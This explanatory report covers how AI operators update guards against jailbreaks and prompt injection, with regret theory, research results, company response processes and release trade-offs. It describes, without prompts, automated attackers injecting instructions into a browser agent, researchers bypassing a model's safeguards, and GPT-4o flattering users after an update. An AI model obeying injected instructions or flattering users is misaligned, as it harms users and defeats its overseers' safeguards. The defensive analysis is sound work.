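Online learning theory makes no assumption about how attacks change. In each round t, the defence uses a setting x_t and then suffers a loss f_t(x_t), which can count both successful attacks and needless refusals. Its regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x).

The second sum is the loss from the best single setting in hindsight.

A standard method for keeping regret low is online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich analysed in 2003. After each round, the defence moves a step against the gradient of that round's loss:

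x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f_t(x_t).

If this takes it outside the permitted range, it moves to the nearest permitted setting.

The proof that this works is short. Let u be any fixed setting, D the greatest distance between two permitted settings, and G the steepest slope of any loss. One step changes the squared distance to u as follows:

|x_{t+1} − u|² ≤ |x_t − u|² − 2η∇f_t(x_t) · (x_t − u) + η²G².

If every loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, then ∇f_t(x_t) · (x_t − u) is at least f_t(x_t) − f_t(u). Adding up all the rounds gives

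R_T ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

and choosing η = D/(G√T) gives R_T ≤ DG√T.

If D and G are both 1, regret is at most 10 after 100 rounds and at most 100 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The defence eventually does almost as well on average as the best fixed setting, whatever attacks arrive.

A guard with no regret, meaning one that does as well as the best fixed setting, may still do badly. Suppose pupils pretend to be teachers for 500 days and then send one-line drafts for the next 500, and the guard can watch for only one trick at a time. Any fixed setting fails on half the days, so a guard with no regret could too.

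A more demanding comparison is with a defence that changes. Let u_1, …, u_T be its settings and C_T the total distance it moves between them. Cutler and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Lijun Zhang and colleagues, whose adaptive gradient method keeps regret against any such sequence to the order of

√(T(1 + C_T)).

If the comparison defence never changes, the bound reduces to √T. If it switches once, from watching for teachers to watching for drafts, C_T is 1 and the bound is only 1.4 times as large. In the long run, the tutor's guard would do nearly as well as one that made the switch on exactly the right day.

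The guarantee weakens as the comparison defence moves more. If the best setting moves by 0.01 every day, C_T is about 0.01T and the bound is roughly 0.1T, or 0.1 a day, however long the defence learns. Similarly, no step size brings the error in the lag-and-noise model to zero.

These guarantees concern summed losses, so one disastrous failure in 10,000 rounds hardly affects them. They also assume that the developer measures losses correctly, which requires a reliable judge. The proof needs convex losses, which the large neural networks in current guards don't have.

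### When the attacker reacts

Ordinary regret takes the sequence of attacks as given, but a real attacker would have behaved differently against a different defence.

In an invented example, the tutor's guard can explain its refusals or give no reason. This choice doesn't affect the same day's attacks, but explanations help pupils write better ones the next day. On that next day, 50 attacks succeed if the guard gave explanations and 10 if it did not.

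A guard that always explains lets through 50 attacks a day. To calculate its ordinary regret, we change the guard's choice each day but keep the pupils' behaviour the same. The same 50 attacks still succeed, so the regret is zero. But if the guard had never explained, the pupils would have behaved differently, and 40 fewer attacks would have succeeded each day.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to include this difference:

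E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

The loss in round t now depends on every choice so far. The second sum is the loss the defence would have had if it had chosen y from the beginning and the attacker had reacted to that. In the example, policy regret grows by 40 a day.

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can get low ordinary regret by provoking the attacker into making every option equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the attacker adapts.

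No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive attacker. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses only the learner's first choice. Suppose the learner has some probability p above zero of choosing option y first. The attacker causes a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner began with y, and no loss otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while sticking to any other option would have caused no loss. If there are two options, the learner chooses one of them first with a probability of at least a half, so an attacker who targets that option makes the learner lose at least half of the later rounds on average. Ordinary regret is still zero, because nothing the learner does after the first round changes its loss.

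The attacker in this proof is artificial, but some first mistakes are permanent in practice too. If an agent lets somebody copy a list of passwords on its first day, no later change to the agent will make the passwords secret again. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all attackers, but it doesn't show that learning is useless against ordinary ones.

Arora and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows how the defence learns. The defence uses EXP3, a standard method that chooses among several options according to probabilities it assigns them. The attacker repeats EXP3's calculations and sets the loss for each option equal to its probability of being chosen. EXP3 ends up choosing evenly among the options and keeps losing at a constant rate. If the defence had stuck to any one option, its loss per round would have kept shrinking.

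A guarantee becomes possible if the attacker's behaviour depends only on the defence's last m choices. The learner then holds each choice for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and learns from the average loss over the batch. During the first m rounds of a batch the attacker may still be reacting to the previous choice, but the rest show how well the present one works. If the original method has regret R(J) after J rounds, policy regret is at most

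τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

If R(J) = √J, T is a million and m is 1, batches of 100 rounds limit policy regret to about 20,100, or 2% of the rounds. The lesson for a developer is to keep a new version of a guard in place long enough for attackers to respond before judging it, since a guard can look excellent on its first day simply because nobody has found its weaknesses yet.

When Cutler and colleagues extend their tracking results to data that react to the learner, their method's target becomes a setting that is best for the data that setting provokes. Another setting might provoke fewer attacks and do better overall.

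### Charging for each change

The bounds above treat changes as free. In practice, each update takes work and testing time, and it may cause forgetting or needless refusals.

Suppose that each change costs c and the developer updates only every τ rounds. If each stretch of τ rounds counts as one long round, a regret of √T becomes τ√(T/τ), or √(Tτ). The changes cost at most cT/τ. The sum is smallest when

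τ = (2c)^(2/3) T^(1/3).

If each change takes eight times the resources, the best interval between changes is four times as long. A rule in a safety memory takes fewer resources to change than the weights of the protected model, so it can reasonably change more often.

A penalty for each change also does more harm when the developer sees less. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) compares two cases, each with a penalty of 1 per change. If the learner sees how every option would have done, its regret over T rounds can stay near √T. If it sees only the result of the option it used, the best any method can guarantee is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

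The difference arises because a learner that sees only the results of the option it is using has to switch options to compare them. A developer can avoid some of this switching by logging messages and running them through several candidate guards. This shows roughly how each guard would have done, as long as attackers would have sent the same messages to each one.

Dekel and colleagues also proved that if a method has the usual √T guarantee but was designed without considering switching costs, an attacker can force it to switch in a large share of all rounds.

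When each switch carries a penalty, holding one choice throughout each block of rounds is nearly the best approach. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that a learner can improve on it by a logarithmic factor. Gan's method makes up to four switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to observations close to a switch. Little else has time to change around a switch, so a difference between the results just before and just after it probably comes from the switch itself. Both results assume that the attacker fixed the losses in advance. If the attacker reacts to the defence, the observations just after a switch may be misleading.

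### Updating while an attack is under way

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (October 2025) tests a defence that learns fast enough to update while an attacker is still refining a prompt.

A small language model rewrites each message before the protected model sees it. The researchers first trained this rewriter to recover the plain harmful request from a disguised one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that led the protected model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. They excluded the attack method under test from this training.

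Once in use, the rewriter updates after every five messages. If the protected model refuses a message, the system treats the message as an attack and trains the rewriter to make that refusal more reliable. The system recognises refusals by checking for 208 stock phrases.

This avoids the need for a separate judge, but if the protected model wrongly refuses a teacher, the system learns to refuse that teacher more firmly. The system also learns nothing from a successful attack, because the model did not refuse it.

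To restrain repeated updates in one direction, the researchers keep a running average of past gradients. They split each new gradient into a part parallel to that average, g∥, and a part at right angles to it, g⊥. The update uses

g′ = λg∥ + g⊥, with λ = 0.01.

If past updates mostly moved along the first of two axes and the new gradient is (3, 1), the system uses (0.03, 1). This nearly removes the part that repeats past updates and keeps the new part in full.

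In the lag-and-noise model, repeated movement in one direction could reflect real drift, and damping it would increase the lag. Damping makes more sense here because successive versions of one attacker's prompt are far from independent. But if many unrelated attackers adopted the same new trick, the defence would be slow to adapt.

The tests used five attack methods that refine their prompts against the defended model. On Llama 3, the average attack success rate was 94% without a defence, 55% with the rewriter frozen after its initial training, and 32% when the rewriter continued to learn. Initial training therefore accounted for 39 percentage points of the reduction, and continued learning for another 23.

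These figures don't show how much the defence learns within a single attempt. The rewriter kept its updates through a shuffled stream of about 2,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless test items, so it could also learn from earlier attempts on other subjects.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing damping raised attack success on Llama 3 by 10.9 percentage points, while removing replay of harmful and harmless examples from the original training data raised it by only 1.1. Damping therefore mattered much more in this test. Replay might matter more over a longer period, or in a test that returned to old attacks after many updates.

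The evidence on ordinary use is weaker. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when the protected model assigns a higher probability to a good reference answer. On Llama 3 it was 7.4 without a defence, 6.8 with the frozen rewriter and 7.0 with continued learning. The rewriter seems to have improved ordinary prompts, and the updates reversed a little of that improvement. But perplexity doesn't count refusals, so it is a poor check for whether the system refuses more ordinary prompts, the most likely side effect of learning from its own refusals.

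### Learning from a hundred scenarios

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) trained the defending model itself. The system, whose name stands for "continual learning as a service", records an agent's conversations during use and trains on them in the background.

The defender was Qwen3-8B, instructed to follow several rules at once, such as keeping a codeword secret and always writing formal English. The attacker, also a language model, had up to three attempts per scenario to make the defender break a rule. It was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and it kept examples of what had worked. A program checked the answers, so the defender didn't depend on a model's judgement.

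The experiment used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. After each group, the researchers tested the defender on all five groups. They compared three training methods with a version that left the weights unchanged and kept feedback from past attacks in its prompt.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
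| Past feedback in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement learning methods that learn from whether the defender passed or failed. SDPO also uses written feedback. A slowly changing copy of the defender, called the teacher, reads the feedback, and the defender trains to give answers similar to the teacher's without seeing the feedback.

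With SDPO, the defender learned a lot from at most 300 attack messages. Its final success rate of 75.2% includes scenarios it had trained on, so 61.2% is a better estimate for new scenarios. That is still more than twice the success rate without learning.

Part of this efficiency came from reusing data. When SDPO discarded each recorded exchange after one update, its final success was 45.3%. Keeping exchanges for up to 50 updates raised it to 75.2%. REINFORCE++ improved from 31.2% to 43.9% when it kept exchanges for 25 updates, but its training collapsed when it kept them for 50. Old exchanges become less useful as the defender changes, because they come from an earlier version of it.

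The learning rate had similar limits. If it was too high, the defender's behaviour collapsed within one or two groups of scenarios, and if it was too low, the defender hadn't adapted by the time the next group began. Fallah and colleagues chose the settings for each method by testing them on this task. An operator facing unknown attacks would have to choose them with less information.

Keeping feedback in the prompt didn't help, although Le and colleagues had greatly reduced attacks by showing SED's agent similar attacks from the past. SED retrieved a few relevant examples, whereas this version kept as much recent feedback as would fit. The rules also changed from one scenario to the next, so most of the stored feedback may have been irrelevant.

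Fallah and colleagues report no test of ordinary requests. Every message in training was an attack, and after a failure the model received feedback that the user's message had been adversarial. A defender could learn from this to distrust all users. The forgetting figures wouldn't show this, because they measure only resistance to earlier attacks.

### Combining fast and slow updates

A defence can learn at more than one speed. SDPO combines two, because its teacher moves only 1% of the way towards the defender at each update. Fallah and colleagues credit this slow teacher with making older data usable. But SDPO also used written feedback, which the other two training methods lacked, so comparing the methods doesn't show how much the teacher contributed.

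Khodadadian combines learning speeds by running several trackers at once, with step sizes of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The system averages their predictions, giving more weight to trackers with a smaller total error so far. It needs 11 trackers for 1,000 rounds. Its expected total squared error is then at most that of the best tracker plus 8B² ln 11, where B is the radius of the region that contains every possible target. If B = 1, the extra error is at most about 0.019 per round.

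The developer therefore doesn't need to know the drift or the noise in advance. But to compare the trackers, the method needs a separate, unbiased observation of the right setting in every round. For a guard, this might mean a small daily sample of messages that people label carefully. The result is purely theoretical and covers much simpler learners than a language model.

The most practical approach is probably a quick, narrow block followed by slower retraining. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 45 times a day and a retrained guard takes three days to prepare. Without a temporary block, 135 attacks succeed before the guard is ready. If the developer adds a rule after the first day that stops two thirds of the attacks but also refuses 100 legitimate requests a day, the total falls to 75 successful attacks, and the rule refuses 200 legitimate requests before the guard is ready. If the developer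 then forgets to remove the rule, it will refuse about 36,500 legitimate requests in a year, mostly to stop attacks that the new guard would catch anyway.

The evidence for this design is indirect. Text patterns worked well in *Rapid Response* until the attack changed, so a pattern could plausibly block an attack while a guard is being trained. But Peng and colleagues compared patterns and retraining as alternatives and didn't use one after the other. A round of retraining at Sangfor takes most of a day, and a temporary rule could provide protection during that time.

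Blocking rules can also interfere with retraining the guard. Once a rule blocks a message, the protected model never answers it, so a judge can't check the answer to see whether the attack would have worked. If the developer labels every blocked message as an attack and retrains the guard on them, the guard will learn the rule's mistakes and keep making them after the rule is removed. The developer should keep the blocked messages but have someone label them independently before retraining on them.

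## Testing, releasing and withdrawing updates

While an operator tests an update, the attack that prompted it keeps working. But an untested update may do more harm than the attack. Operators can ease this conflict by releasing an update in stages, so that a fault the tests missed affects few people at first.

### The steps to full release

The operator first tests the updated defence on stored messages: old attacks, ordinary requests, and variants of the latest attack that were not in the training set. Next, the operator can run the update alongside the current version. Both versions judge every live message, but only the current version's decisions take effect. The operator then releases the update to a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The operator continues monitoring after the full release and can roll back the update at any stage.

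| Step | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Forgetting | Weakness to attacks that nobody stored |
| New variants | A defence that learned only the exact example | Attacks that adapt to the new version |
| Ordinary requests | Needless refusals of familiar kinds | Refusals on subjects missing from the set |
| Silent running | Needless refusals in real traffic | Reactions of users and attackers to the new version |
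| Small share of traffic | Crashes, delays and large rises in refusals | Small rises in refusals, and rare attacks |
| Monitoring after full release | Faults that take days or many users to appear | Harm that nobody reports or measures |

Silent running reveals a guard's needless refusals much faster than a small release does. Suppose the illustrative service, which gets a million requests a day, refuses 2% of legitimate requests, and an update raises this to 2.1%. In a release to 1% of traffic, needless refusals would rise from about 200 to 210 a day. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 14, so the operator would need more than two weeks to be confident of the rise. Silent running on all traffic would find at least 1,000 messages a day that only the new version would block, and a person could read a sample of them the same afternoon.

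The 1% of traffic would also contain only about one attack a day, so evidence that the update stops attacks has to come almost entirely from tests.

Silent running works less well for the protected model itself. The operator can compare two answers to the same message, but can't see how the user would have replied to the new answer. An agent running silently could also send a second copy of an email, so the operator has to simulate its actions.

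Testing a guard on its own can miss faults in the system around it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute tested the whole product and found settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Retraining a guard can't fix those settings, because the guard never acts on the content.

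Tests by human attackers are the hardest to repeat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of such testing on a successor to guard models that Anthropic uses. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works consistently across all the harmful questions in the test. No operator can do this much testing for every update, so confidence in a quickly retrained guard rests partly on tests of an earlier version. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that its largest human tests involved earlier guards. The deployed guards were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives, so they might be easier to get past.

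### How OpenAI updated Atlas

OpenAI updated its Atlas browser agent in December 2025 after the company's automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, found a new class of prompt injections. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again several times. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

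Some of the resulting attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI retrained the agent, prioritising the attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users with stronger safeguards.

Attacks seen in use go through the same process. OpenAI imitates the techniques of outside attackers, looks for related weaknesses, and changes the model or its safeguards in response.

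OpenAI does not say how much time passed between discovery and release, and it gives no figures for the update's effect on attacks or refusals. Its account is therefore good evidence of how the process works, but not of its effectiveness.

OpenAI also says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check any action it asks them to confirm, and give it narrow tasks. These precautions limit the damage from attacks OpenAI hasn't found yet.

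### Google's quick fixes and slower retraining

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar process for the assistant in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, rewarded outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check that it is new, classify it and assign someone to handle it. A separate system generates variants of the attacks for training and testing.

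For an immediate threat, Google staff can change a setting, for example to block a text pattern, restrict which tools the assistant may use in sequence, or require the user to confirm an action. Retraining follows more slowly. The evidence on learning speed only indirectly supported this combination of a quick block and a later retrained guard. Gavish confirms that Google uses it, but gives no times or success rates.

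To test an update, Google simulates attacks on several of its products with and without the new defence. It also keeps some generated variants out of training. These tests can show whether the defence learned the known attacks, but an adaptive attacker would then try others. SecurityWeek reports that adapting the attack raised its success rate against defences for Gemini 2.0, an earlier Google model, in 16 of 24 cases.

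### Anthropic's rapid response

Anthropic tested the *Rapid Response* method on about 16,000 prompts from human attackers. It split the prompts by date, retrained a guard on variants of the earlier half, and tested the guard on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Training a guard on earlier attacks and testing it on later ones is better than dividing the attacks at random, because a deployed guard also faces attacks that come after its training data. But the people who wrote the later attacks were targeting an older guard, so they had no chance to adapt to the retrained one.

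The retrained guard also blocked more harmless material. On a set of advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected training on more harmless biology to help.

To learn about new attacks, Anthropic monitors use, pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets, and rewards people who report universal jailbreaks. In 2025 it paid up to $26,000 per jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000.

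### Published response times

Companies have published few response times, and those they have published measure different things.

| Case | Time | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, retraining a guard | 30–40 minutes to build, 1–2 hours to test | Excludes release, which can take days |
| Anthropic, adjusting its guards | Often 1–10 days | The planned response to most jailbreaks |
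| Anthropic, a new kind of defence | Weeks to months | The planned response to fundamental weaknesses |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Within one business day | From report to fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | 19 days | From suspending access to restoring it |

In the first row, a guard could be ready within three hours and still take days to reach users, so faster training would hardly help.

The one-day fix repaired two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Researchers at CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, combined these vulnerabilities with an attack on the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. Ordinary software flaws are probably quicker to repair than a model's tendency to obey injected instructions, so the one-day figure may not indicate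 how long retraining takes.

Anthropic considers a response within days acceptable because the threats it focuses on, such as developing a biological weapon, would require dozens of questions over weeks or months. It expects a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each fix takes five days, such jailbreaks must appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days to meet that expectation. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if an attacker needs only a little help.

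The Fable 5 case took longer partly because a government was involved. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

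Anthropic says weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report. It nevertheless trained a new guard, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. The new guard also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, but an older model answers the flagged requests, so a false positive does less harm than a refusal would.

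Some of Fable 5's false positives lasted longer. Anthropic had deliberately set its guards to block many requests that were probably harmless. On 7 August, two months after launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a correction. In the company's tests, it reduced the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed users to search for vulnerabilities.

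### How long to test

A calculation with invented numbers shows what testing time is worth. Suppose that an attack costs 10 units for every hour without an update, and that releasing a bad update costs 10,000. The chance that the update is bad starts at 5% and falls as testing finds faults and the developer fixes them. After t hours it is 0.05e^(−0.2t), so it halves about every three and a half hours. The expected cost is

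C(t) = 10t + 500e^(−0.2t).

Immediate release has an expected cost of 500. Waiting adds 10 units an hour and at first removes risk at a rate of 100 units an hour, but that rate falls as fewer faults remain. The two are equal when

100e^(−0.2t) = 10, which gives t = ln(10)/0.2 ≈ 11.5 hours.

The expected cost is then about 165, with 115 from the attack and 50 from the remaining risk. After two days it is back up to 480, nearly as high as with no testing.

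More generally, let a be the hourly cost of the attack, p the initial chance of a bad update, L the cost of releasing one, and k the rate at which testing reduces the chance. The best delay is

t* = ln(kpL/a)/k,

or zero if kpL is no larger than a. A quick rollback lowers L because a bad update does less damage before the operator withdraws it:

| Cost of a bad update | Best delay | Expected cost |
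|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11.5 hours | 165 |
| 5,000 | 8.0 hours | 130 |
| 2,000 | 3.5 hours | 85 |
| 1,000 | None | 50 |

Releasing the update to a small share of traffic first also lowers L, but the rest of the traffic stays exposed to the attack in the meantime. An operator should therefore count the hours a staged release takes as delay too.

A temporary block, by contrast, makes it worth testing an update for longer. If the block stops two thirds of the attacks, the hourly loss falls from 10 to about 3.3 and the best delay rises to 17 hours. Even with the longer delay, the expected loss falls from 165 to about 73, not counting any legitimate requests the block refuses.

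If the attack does 100 units of harm an hour instead of 10, the best delay is zero. An operator therefore needs a quick way to estimate how serious an attack is. A draft scale from Anthropic rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can use it, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that reveals a vulnerability every scanner already detects rates 0, though the same jailbreak would have been serious before anybody knew of the vulnerability. For the most severe class, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

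The formula assumes that enough testing will eventually find any fault. Suppose instead that two of the initial five percentage points of risk come from faults the tests can't detect. The best delay falls to about nine hours, because testing can remove less of the risk, and the expected cost rises to about 340. Running the same tests for longer won't find those faults, so the operator needs different tests or a better rollback.

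### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The US company CrowdStrike makes security software, called a sensor, that runs on its customers' computers. It frequently updates the sensor with files, known as Rapid Response Content, that contain patterns for recognising new attacks. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly.

The fault had been there since February. A new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In every test, and in the first four patterns CrowdStrike released, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. A pattern released on 19 July was the first to require a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read beyond the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

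A program that checked each file before release missed the fault because it assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the file because of the March tests, its trust in the program, and the earlier successful releases. None of these had tested a specific value in the 21st field, so the four earlier successes were no evidence that the fifth release would be safe.

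CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company skipped these stages for pattern files because it wanted them to keep up with attackers. A small first release would probably have exposed the fault quickly, since the fault crashed computers during ordinary operation. If 1% of the affected machines had received the file first, about 80,000 would have crashed.

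The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. Many others were already stuck in a loop of restarts, as TechTarget reports, so they couldn't easily receive a correction. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the changes that followed. The sensor now checks that a value exists before reading it, and tests put specific values in every field. CrowdStrike also tests each new pattern and releases it to successively larger groups, pausing between groups to watch for crashes or false alarms. Customers can decide when and where to accept the files. Two outside firms also began reviewing the sensor's code.

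### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them and encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. This was not a defence update, but the harmful change passed the same kinds of release test that defence updates go through.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked useful separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

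Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users. The automated results were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The users liked the new model, as one would expect of a model that flatters them. Some experts said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' favourable response.

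A small release can mislead a defence operator in the same way. If the operator judges an update mainly by how many messages it blocks, one that blocks too many will look like an improvement.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everybody on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. It started a full rollback on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

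Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was expert judgement and the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

### Automatic release or human approval

Speed is the main argument for automatic release. An automated system can respond at night and check small updates without fatigue. Faster release can also protect people from attackers who study the fix. Android Authority reports that once a fix appears in the public code of Google's Chrome browser, attackers try to work out the flaw and use it against people who haven't updated. Google is testing two security releases a week instead of one to shorten the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

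An AI company that runs its own model can update everybody at once, but a staged release creates a similar gap. An attacker with accounts on both versions can compare the two models' responses and perhaps infer which attack the update stops. This matters most when the company found the attack itself and nobody outside the company knows about it yet.

The main argument for human approval is that people may notice faults the tests weren't designed to find. The earlier calculation gives a rough estimate of this benefit. After 11.5 hours of testing, the remaining risk is equivalent to 50 units of exposure. A two-hour review adds 20 units, so it reduces the total only if the reviewer would catch more than 40% of the remaining bad updates. Waiting 12 hours for a reviewer to wake up adds 120 units, which is more than even a perfect reviewer could save.

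But if the tests have the blind spots described above, the remaining risk amounts to about 250 units, and a two-hour review is worthwhile if the reviewer catches only 8% of the remaining bad updates. Even the 12-hour wait can be worthwhile if she catches about half.

A reviewer adds little to testing if she looks only at the test results. In the GPT-4o case, the people who approved the release trusted the test results over the experts who had used the model. A reviewer of a defence update would be more useful if she read some of the requests that only the new version blocks and tried a few requests of her own.

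Automatic release is most reasonable for a narrow rule against an attack already under way, if the rule expires after a day or so and the operator can withdraw it within minutes. The tests should include fixed examples with labels that don't come from the defence's own judge. A safety check such as Noor and Jiang's gate could pass narrow rules automatically and hold broad ones for a person to review.

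Human approval makes more sense for new weights in the protected model, since they affect every user, and for updates that make a guard more permissive, since a rollback can't retrieve stolen data. It is also worth the delay when outsiders supplied much of the training data and might have poisoned it, or when an update uses part of the system for the first time, as the pattern with a specific 21st value did. These reviews need not be slow; at Sangfor, human work is only a small part of each round of retraining.

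A rollback also needs rules about who may order it. If computers start crashing, the system should withdraw the update automatically. A rise in refusals is harder to interpret, because an attacker might cause false alarms to get a defence update withdrawn and make the old attack work again. The operator can keep the temporary block ready to restore when the update is withdrawn. After the rollback, somebody should check the data that the faulty version produced before it goes into the next round of training.
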